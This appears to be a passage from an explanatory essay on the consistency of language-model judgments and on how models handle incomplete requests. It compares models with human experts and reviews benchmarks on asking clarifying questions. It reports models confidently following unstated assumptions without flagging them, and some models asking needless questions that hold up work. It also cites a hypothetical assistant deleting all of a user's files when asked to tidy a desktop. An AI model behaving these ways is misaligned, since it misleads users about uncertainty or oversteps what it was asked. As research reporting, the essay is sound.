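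In one experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown computer program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Of 11 people, 2 said yes. All ten runs of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes, with the explanation that every number so far was odd. But the numbers also fit other rules, such as "in the teens or thirties", and people seemed to allow for that. Wu and colleagues picked this example because the models' answers differed so much from people's, so it isn't typical.

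Asking a model to predict how people's answers would be distributed gives a closer match than running it repeatedly and counting its own answers. On text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 when it predicted the distribution directly and 0.29 with repeated runs, where 0 is a perfect match. Asking for percentages is therefore the more accurate way to estimate how testers would split on Natalie's problem.

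Giving a model different identities doesn't make its answers as varied as people's either. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in an auction game. In each of 60 rounds, sellers set a reserve price, the lowest price they would accept, from 0 to 100. For each model, the researchers created 40 sellers with the age, gender and field of study of real participants. The standard deviation of reserve prices was 23.3 for people and between 7.6 and 11.7 for the models. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the models' decisions correlated above 0.99 with those in the earlier run.

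The models earned slightly more than people, 33.0 to 34.5 per round compared with 32.8, and Feng and colleagues describe their behaviour as rational and profit-maximising. The auction prices don't quite fit that description. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a bidder values the item below $r$, and $f(r)$ is the corresponding density, the best reserve price satisfies

$$1 - F(r) = r\,f(r).$$

The best price in the game is 42 for one distribution of bidders and 63 for the other, however many bidders there are. The models' prices varied little but were too low, with averages between 16 and 23, further from the best price than the people's average of 27. The models probably still earned more than the people because some people set extreme prices and lost sales. In a second game, about how many newspapers to order, the models' orders clustered near the best quantity.

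Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of this research for managers, adds that models often react more sharply than people to small changes. In the auction, however, people reacted more. As the number of bidders rose from four to ten, people raised their prices to nearly 40, while the models kept theirs between 20 and 26.

### Steady answers to incomplete tasks

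Researchers have often assumed that a model's answers will vary when a request is incomplete, which would let a user detect the gap by asking several times. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025.

One example asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The person who set the task wanted the largest whole number but didn't specify that in the description.

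Richter and Papadakis used altered versions of 378 short tasks from MBPP, a public set of programming problems, along with two other sets. Some descriptions were ambiguous, some left out a requirement and some contradicted themselves. A model wrote ten programs for each description, and the researchers ran all ten on the same test inputs. They measured inconsistency as the chance that two of the ten programs, picked at random, gave different outputs on a random input.

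Inconsistency was, on average, 2.79 times as high as with the original descriptions. Yet all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration, and on 50% to 66% of those whose descriptions left out a requirement. The average can still be high because a minority of tasks with very varied programs can raise it a lot.

Missing information makes a model's answers vary between runs only if the model has several default assumptions with similar probabilities. If one default has a probability of 99%, there is about a 90% chance that ten runs will all follow it ($0.99^{10}$), whether or not the user wants it.

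These steady answers were often wrong. On 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and none passed the original tests, compared with about 10% of the original tasks. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because no program can meet contradictory requirements, and an incomplete description may not reveal what its author wanted. But the user would have had no warning, and a tool that asks clarifying questions only when a model's programs disagree would not have asked any.

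Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning that a request is incomplete. Suppose half of all requests are incomplete, and ten runs all agree on 60% of incomplete requests and 90% of complete ones. (The 60% is within the range that Richter and Papadakis found for MBPP, and the other figures are invented.) If the runs disagree, the chance that the request is incomplete is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If they all agree, it is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), still 40%.

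More runs help only slowly. With 25 programs per task, 24% to 62% of the altered MBPP tasks still produced identical behaviour. To be 95% confident that no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of future answers would differ, a user needs

$$k = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}$$

identical answers in a row. Ten identical answers rule out only alternatives that would appear more than 26% of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes about 300 answers, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. And 300 identical answers would only establish what the model assumes, not whether the user agrees.

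### Another chatbot or another day

Switching to another model usually changes an answer more than repeating the question does. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbots twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. The five were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5. They scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, giving 16,500 judgements.

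On the presidential actions, two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, while different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88, except for the two settings of Opus 5, which differed by only 0.38. Using both settings therefore adds little as a second opinion. For Gemini and the Claude chatbots, answers from the same chatbot 25 days apart differed by only 0.46 to 0.62 points.

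The same-day figures probably understate how much a user's answers would vary. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed between days. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. One more day of news can hardly have changed the effects of a law passed years earlier, so Vasilyev attributes most of the extra difference to the change in order.

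Companies can also change a chatbot without making it obvious to users. When Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service mid-month, the chatbot's average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On five days in September, 8% and 14% of the scores from the two settings of Opus 5 were zero, compared with at most 2.5% on other days, and nothing in the interface explained why. Vasilyev therefore recommends checking an important judgement with more than one chatbot and on more than one day.

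Different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs in only about 4% of comparisons, and all five ranked the four administrations in the same order. Their agreement doesn't make the ranking correct. Vasilyev notes that models trained on similar data may share errors and earlier studies typically found left-of-centre leanings in models.

Models also resemble one another in open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported very similar answers from more than 70 models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study didn't compare these with human answers. Many people would also give the same answer if asked to complete "as busy as a", so identical answers aren't necessarily a fault of the models.

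*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers as well as answers from 23 models in 13 languages. The average similarity between answers was 0.857 for the same model, 0.750 for different models and about 0.66 for different people. Answers therefore varied more between models than within one model, but they varied most between people.

### The same expert twice

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) points out that an earlier study wasn't quite fair in comparing two runs of one model with the answers of two different people. It would be fairer to ask one person twice, but people tend to remember their first answer.

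Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, reduced this problem by hiding repeated tasks among many others. Seven experienced software professionals estimated the hours they would need for changes to a web-based system. They worked through 60 estimates in three sessions about a month apart, and six of the tasks appeared twice.

When participants estimated the same task twice, the larger estimate exceeded the smaller by 71% on average, with a median of 50%. One participant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30. For at least one task, each of the seven participants gave an estimate that was at least double their other one. They had the system's documentation but not its source code, so they may have made different assumptions about the code each time.

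Different people varied even more. Applying the same measure to the published first estimates of every two participants gives a median difference of about 90%. So people, like models, differ more from each other than from themselves:

| What was compared | Same person or model twice | Two different people or models |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' scores for presidential actions, average difference | 0.27–0.55 points | 0.67–0.88 points, apart from the two Opus settings |
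| Models' open-ended answers, similarity (higher means more alike) | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Professionals' estimates of hours, median difference | 50% | About 90% |

Nobody gave models these 60 tasks, so the experiment can't show whether models would be more consistent than the professionals. Consistency also wouldn't make them accurate. Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that someone who answers "10 hours" for every task is perfectly consistent. In their small group, the people who had estimated more accurately in an earlier experiment weren't clearly more consistent.

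### Physicians, psychologists and models

People can also disagree because they interpret a question differently. In Poland, disability boards decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs" alone. The person's family can receive significant resources if the board says yes, but assessors have to interpret what counts as a basic life need.

Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, asked 18 physicians and 17 psychologists to rate ten fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia on their level of functioning, from 1 to 5, and to decide whether each needed care. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged two versions of every case three times.

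| Group | Average number of people granted care, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.35 |
| Physicians | 3.67 |
| Models | 3.57 |

Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, so those ratings don't seem to explain the gap between them. In interviews, most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs among basic life needs. Most physicians focused on physical needs and self-care, such as eating, dressing and walking. Most models gave definitions close to the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also listed communication, but it didn't grant care more often as a result.

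The difference between models and psychologists is less certain than the published test statistics suggest. They fit a calculation with 42 sets of model answers (seven models, three runs and two versions of the cases), which counts each model six times. This is the same mistake as counting Natalie's 30 runs as 30 respondents. If each model counts once and most of the spread is between models, the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors. The difference between physicians and psychologists avoids this problem because it comes from 35 separate people, though that is still a small group.

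Wodziński and colleagues also found no significant relationship between ratings of functioning and decisions to grant care, among either the experts or the models. They call this inconsistent, since people with lower ratings should get care more often. However, they seem to have compared each respondent's ratings with the total number of people that respondent granted care. This comparison might miss a connection if, for example, two assessors both granted care to the people they rated lowest but used different cutoffs. Comparing the rating and the decision for each case would be a better test.

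The two questions also measure different things. One of the fictional cases was a ten-year-old boy with severe reading difficulties but normal emotional and social development. An assessor could reasonably rate his functioning as impaired without concluding that he needs constant care.

### Error or useful variety

Nanyang Technological University describes human variability as "not an error but a central feature" of how people decide. This variability can still be harmful. If one person estimates that a task will take 80 hours and later estimates 30 for the same task, at least one estimate is badly wrong. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, cites two experiments at NeurIPS, an AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so acceptance depended heavily on luck.

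Variety can still improve an estimate, because people's errors partly cancel out. Arbuzov divides error into a bias that all judges share, a bias particular to each judge, and chance variation from one occasion to the next. Call the shared bias $b$ and the standard deviations of the other two parts $s$ and $e$. If $n$ judges with independent individual biases each answer $m$ times, the average of their answers has an expected squared error of

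$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{e^2}{nm}.$$

Running one model repeatedly reduces only the last term. Suppose that $b = 1$, $s = 3$ and $e = 1$ for both people and models. The average of a hundred runs of one model has an expected squared error of 1 + 9 + 0.01, or about 10, whereas the average of single answers from ten people has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.9 + 0.1, or 2. For the same reason, adding another person's guess usually reduces the error more than adding a second guess from the same person.

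Using several judges helps less if they share errors, as the models did in Arbel and Hoffman's contract study. By Arbuzov's calculation, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges.

Averaging doesn't resolve a disagreement about what a question means. Adding physicians to a disability board would give a more precise estimate of how physicians interpret "basic life needs", but they might never consider whether communication is one of those needs. A psychologist who disagrees with them shows that the law is open to interpretation. If a model consistently used the physicians' interpretation, its answers wouldn't reveal this.

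However, it is unfair to applicants if the result depends on who is on the board, even if every interpretation is reasonable. The people responsible for the rules should decide whether communication counts, and assessors should then apply that decision consistently. A model that gives consistent answers could help assessors do this, but its consistency doesn't justify letting it decide whether communication counts.

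Variety is also useful when people can divide up the work. In Natalie's problem, any two different pairs of tests cover all three tests, so two testers who chose independently would run all three 53% of the time. Two testers who followed separate runs of ChatGPT 4.0 would probably both skip the random hero test. Two who talked to each other first could choose different pairs and cover all three.

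## Asking for missing facts, and training models to do it

The simplest way to check an assumption is to ask the user, but models rarely do. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues suggested in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) that a step in training causes this. Developers have people compare a model's replies, then train the model to write the kind they prefer. These raters usually judge a single turn of the conversation. A clarifying question helps only in the next reply, which the raters never see, so the question can look worse than a full answer based on a guess. Raters also didn't write the request, so they may not notice that the guess is wrong for the person who did.

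In the dropout example, when unneeded support cost either 100 or 1,000, asking first saved the college 115 on average. A rater who sees only the question "How much does unneeded support cost?", and no decision, could miss this benefit and might well prefer a confident "Hold".

Herlihy and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4 recommended films to a simulated user with up to four requirements. They scored each recommendation by how many requirements it met. When GPT-4 began by asking a few questions, it scored zero in the first round because it recommended no film, but it did much better in the next round, especially when the original request had revealed at most one requirement. Judging each reply on its own would therefore penalise questions. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that real raters do penalise them, but did not test this.

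Training may also encourage reasoning models to guess. Developers train them heavily on problems with known answers, where asking a question brings no reward. This would be consistent with Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that open models abstained less reliably after extra training in reasoning.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section called "consider context carefully" covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other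 evidence to understand what someone wants.

Using what a person said earlier is a better way to fill a gap than assuming the typical case. If a college manager mentioned last month that tutors were overworked, a model that remembers this has some evidence that unneeded support would strain them further. But the college may have hired more tutors since then, and the manager can't correct the model's assumption that they are still overworked unless the model mentions it.

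The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is close to asking whether the available information is enough to determine the decision, but "as appropriate" leaves the difficult judgement to the model.

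In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so this advice has probably not changed much. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

A developer's guidance describes how it wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

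### Plans that depend on what the dispatcher knows

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a test of whether models ask for the facts that matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The model gets a short request and the organisation's records. An operator knows a few facts that are missing from the records, perhaps that a truck broke down this morning, that a nurse's certificate has lapsed or how many crates a van can hold. The model can question the operator, who may send at most 15 messages, and can use optimisation software to work out a plan. The model is told that its first plan will count. If the operator rejects the plan, the model can revise it up to twice.

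One task is to plan a morning's door-to-door rides with two vehicles, covering the shortest possible distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40. The operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. Tang and colleagues measure the value of such a fact by its regret. Call the loss of a plan $x$ $\ell_0(x)$ if the records are right and $\ell_1(x)$ if the hidden fact holds. The loss is 1 if the plan is infeasible (impossible to carry out). Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan is worse than the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret is the worst loss of the safest plan:

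$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\ \ell_1(x)\}.$$

For vehicle 1's return time, the regret is 0.353 if the model knows only the records. Suppose the shortest plan with an 11:40 return covers 100 km, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic. The shortest plan with a 10:00 return then covers 135.3 km, and a model that doesn't ask has to choose between them blindly:

| Plan | Loss if vehicle 1 can return at 11:40 | Loss if it must return by 10:00 |
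|---|---|---|
| 100 km, vehicle 1 returns after 10:00 | 0 | 1 |
| 135.3 km, vehicle 1 returns by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0 |

The longer plan is safer but could mean driving 35.3 km for nothing. Asking "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" removes the dilemma.

The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This fact sounds just as important, but the same plan is best whether or not it is true, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin. A model that asks about everything will uncover relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what could change its plan should uncover relevant facts more often than twins.

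A missing fact can be bad news without changing the best decision, in which case deciding without it causes no regret. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

The regret also depends on which other facts the model has. In the vehicle task, the operator knows of an unwritten rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. On its own, this rule doesn't change the best plan, but once the model has the other hidden facts, the rule's regret is 0.141. The regret for vehicle 1's return time instead falls from 0.353 to 0.007, presumably because the other facts already force most of the detour. A model therefore can't rank its questions just once at the start.

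Unlike the value of information, regret ignores how likely each possibility is. Suppose unneeded support for a student costs 100 at 99 colleges out of 100 and 1,000 at the other one. With a 30% risk of dropout, a college that doesn't know its own cost should offer support, at an average cost of 76.3. Finding out first would reduce that to 72.3, so it is worth only 4. But the regret would be 1, the maximum, because either choice could turn out to be far from the best one. The two measures are zero in the same cases, when the decision is determinable.

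### What the models found out

Tang and colleagues tested four models, none of them among the strongest of December 2026. With all the facts in front of them, the models' plans were infeasible on only 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask, the share rose to between 58% and 98%:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible | Relevant facts uncovered | Twins uncovered |
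|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

The last two columns count facts that the operator disclosed before the first plan. Apart from GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions, the models uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins.

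Uncovering half of the relevant facts isn't enough when a plan depends on several. Each task has about three relevant facts, so a model with an independent 52% chance of learning each one would learn all three only 14% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were feasible more often, 42% of the time, partly because missing a fact doesn't always make a plan infeasible.

Asking more questions didn't help on the larger tasks. On 17 of these, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but uncovered only 37% of the relevant facts, compared with 39% of the twins.

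The small difference between relevant facts and twins is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. Before asking, a model doesn't know when vehicle 2 has to be back. A deadline of 10:40 changes nothing, but 9:30 might have. Tang and colleagues calculate the regret from the true value, which the model can't see, so asking about a twin can be sensible. A careful planner would still have some idea of which facts might matter. For example, if vehicle 2 gets back at 9:45 in the best plan so far, only a deadline earlier than that could matter. The infeasible plans are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the small difference is.

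The rules of the test also make asking harder than it might be at work. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, because otherwise "Any other constraints?" could reveal everything at once. A real dispatcher might well answer that question with "Yes, vehicle 1 has to be back by ten". But people often can't list everything a newcomer needs to know, so a planner who relied on one open question would still miss things.

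Nineteen people played the operator for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks. In these sessions, 33% of first plans were infeasible, compared with 6% when the model got every fact at the start. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator left the fact out 7% of the time. Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which left the fact out 48% of the time. They used this operator for the results in the table.

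Rejections still helped a lot. The share of GLM-5.3 Flash's plans that were infeasible fell from 98% to 58%, although the model asked almost no questions. But in real work, a planner may not learn that a plan is wrong until it is being carried out, for example when a driver is still on the road at 10:00.

People only answered questions in the study, so it can't show whether an experienced dispatcher would have asked better ones. For a comparison of human and model questions, Tang and colleagues point to a study based on the game Battleship, in which players ask about a hidden board. It found that asking more informative questions did not by itself improve play. But Battleship doesn't require the years of experience that teach dispatchers which details tend to go wrong. Giving dispatchers the same requests, records and limit of 15 messages would show how much that experience helps.

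### When coding agents ask

A coding agent can find many missing facts by reading the code, so it needs to work out which ones only the user can supply. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 real reports of software problems by leaving out important details. Another copy of GPT-4o played the user and answered the agent's questions using the full report.

The better models could make good use of the answers when the prompt required them to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems from the short reports as from the full ones. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

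They were less good at deciding when to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agents a mixture of full and short reports, with a prompt that either allowed questions if anything was unclear or stressed that they were critical to success. The percentages of reports that led to a question were:

| Model | Short report, neutral prompt | Full report, neutral prompt | Short report, strong prompt | Full report, strong prompt |
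|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 more willing to ask and more selective. It made Llama ask almost every time, whether or not anything was missing. Strangely, it made DeepSeek-v2 ask much less. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may respond quite differently.

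Qwen 3 Coder never asked for missing facts, although it fixes software about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 when given the full report. So the habit of asking doesn't simply come with greater ability, which somewhat supports the view that training is responsible.

Even the good results may overstate how well models notice missing information. GPT-4o removed code snippets and error messages aggressively when it shortened the reports, so the short reports look noticeably different from full ones. Incomplete reports from real users tend to contain more technical detail, which could make their gaps harder to spot.

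The models also asked different kinds of questions. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked about four questions on how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, averaged six questions. It sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer and then searched for them anyway. DeepSeek-v2 asked about implementation details that users often wouldn't know. Llama asked fewer questions, but many were as vague as "Are there any existing workarounds?" Users who report a fault can usually say what should have happened, so the Sonnet models' questions made the best use of users' knowledge.

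### Prompts that imitate expert intuition

Kopka and Feufel tried to improve models' decisions without letting them ask questions. They took 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted online, and two doctors agreed on whether each person needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or only self-care. Ten ChatGPT models then judged each case ten times with each of three prompts.

The default prompt asked only for a classification. Another, based on recognition-primed decision making, asked whether the case matched a typical one, what the usual decision would be and whether that decision would work here if the model imagined carrying it out. The last was based on data-frame theory and told the model to form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit and consider alternatives. The percentages of correct answers were:

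| Cases | Default prompt | Recognition prompt | Data-frame prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (2) | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Ordinary appointment (30) | 82.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Self-care (13) | 13.4 | 29.8 | 24.6 |
| All 45 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 66.7 |

The whole improvement comes from the self-care cases. With the default prompt, the models nearly always told these people to see a doctor. That is a natural response to an incomplete description, since an unnecessary appointment is usually less harmful than a missed illness. But accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so a model can score higher by recommending self-care more readily. The set has only two emergencies, so the study can't show whether the prompts would lead models to miss serious illnesses more often.

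The improvement may also have little to do with expert intuition. Both new prompts, unlike the default, required a written analysis before the answer, and writing almost any analysis might have helped. The recognition prompt raised accuracy by an average of 6.1 percentage points for the five models that don't otherwise reason before answering and 2.7 points for the five that do, as we'd expect if writing an analysis was what helped. (Kopka and Feufel report a larger improvement for reasoning models, but they compare odds, not percentage points.) A control prompt that required an analysis without mentioning typical cases would help settle the question.

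The newest models gained almost nothing from the recognition prompt. GPT-5.2 Thinking rose from 52.0% to 53.1%, and GPT-5.2 Instant fell from 57.8% to 56.4%. None of the prompts told the models to name a missing symptom, so at best the prompts produce better default assumptions.

A prompt can help more directly by listing the details that requests usually leave out. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, had a model compare incomplete requests with correct solutions to identify which details a good request should contain. For short programming tasks, its list included whether a function should change its input and whether the order of the results matters. Users can consult such a list when they write a request, or developers can put it in the model's instructions to guide its questions. Putting the list in the instructions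 raised the share of correct programs by about 33 percentage points on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions, and raised accuracy by 14 points on school maths problems, some of which had missing information.

These lists resemble the fixed items of a clinical score. They depend on many solved examples of the same kind of task, so they would be more suitable for a support office that handles hundreds of similar students than for a company deciding on a merger.

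### Teaching a model to name the missing cost

Training can teach a model to identify missing facts. In October 2026, Yamin and colleagues trained six small models, three from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, on decisions like whether to support the student. Half of the cases gave both costs, and the other half left out one or both. Each model had to estimate the probability, identify any missing costs, and choose an action only if it had both costs.

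Before training, the models identified what was missing in 11% to 43% of cases when they answered directly. A model that called every case complete would have scored about 50%, so the models must have reported many gaps that weren't there or named the wrong ones. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them an example helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on several thousand short answers or on written-out reasoning. Training on short answers worked better, raising accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to between 93% and 99.7% for the others. Models trained on written-out reasoning scored between 59% and 93%.

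In the complete cases, the models trained on short answers still chose an action that contradicted their own probability estimate 12% to 27% of the time. They did better than the untrained models did when answering directly, but four of the six did worse than their untrained versions did when asked to reason step by step. Training on written-out reasoning usually led to more errors than training on short answers, with 9% to 50% of decisions wrong. Learning to check for gaps and calculate a decision in the same response seems to have interfered with the calculation.

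Yamin and colleagues solved this by using two models. The first, trained on short answers, checks whether the case includes both costs. If either is missing, it gives the probability, names what is missing and stops. Otherwise, it passes the case to the second model, which they trained only on complete cases, with written-out reasoning. The second model made the wrong decision in 2% to 18% of the cases it received.

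The gain comes from the second model making fewer wrong decisions. Suppose the first model correctly judges whether information is missing 97% of the time, and half of all cases are complete. If it also makes the decisions and gets 20% of them wrong, it handles 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.97 × 0.8 = 87% of all cases correctly. If a second model makes the decisions and gets only 5% wrong, the total is 95%. These figures are invented, but the real ones are similar. A single model trained on short answers handled 78% to 94% of cases correctly, while the pair handled 88% to 99% for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma model, the pair came within two percentage points of the single model.

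This is a much narrower skill than noticing gaps in an ordinary request. Only two things could be missing, and the prompt described the possibilities. Someone asking a chatbot whether to release software on Friday wouldn't list what might be missing. The training also teaches models not to decide when a cost is missing, so a trained model might withhold a decision even when every plausible figure would lead to the same choice. Including cases that give a range for the missing cost would be one way to teach models when they can still decide.

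The trained models also identify what information is missing but do not go on to obtain it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that future work should teach models to do so and test the two-model approach on larger systems.

### When a question costs more than it saves

Models can also ask too many questions. Herlihy and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask about important details only if they were missing. When a request revealed very little, the model tended to ask more than three questions at once. A gentler prompt to consider whether it had enough information hardly changed its behaviour.

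Whether a model should ask more questions depends on how often requests are incomplete. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested a moderate prompt, between the neutral and strong ones, that told the agent to check that it had all the necessary information. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked questions about 91% of the short reports, up from 19%, and 24% of the full ones, up from none. Herlihy and colleagues, using another model as a classifier, judged 24% of 600 real chatbot requests to be severely underspecified. If a chatbot asked questions at the same rates, the moderate prompt would produce about 17 more useful exchanges and 18 more needless ones per 100 such requests. If only 5% of requests were incomplete, it would produce about 4 more useful exchanges and 23 more needless ones.

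Even the second ratio may be acceptable if a needless question takes ten seconds to answer and a wrong guess wastes an afternoon. It is a poor ratio if the agent is working overnight and one question about a file name holds everything up until morning. Simulations don't help much in finding the right balance, because simulated users don't get annoyed and quit. Herlihy and colleagues cite studies in which people answered clarifying questions from search engines and older chatbots, but people may be less patient with a model they expect to do the work for them.

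An agent can avoid much of this burden by looking up what it can before it asks, as the Claude Sonnet models did. If a mistake would be easy to undo, the agent can also state its assumption and carry on. An agent that tidies a desktop by moving files into folders can say where it put them, but it should ask before it deletes any.
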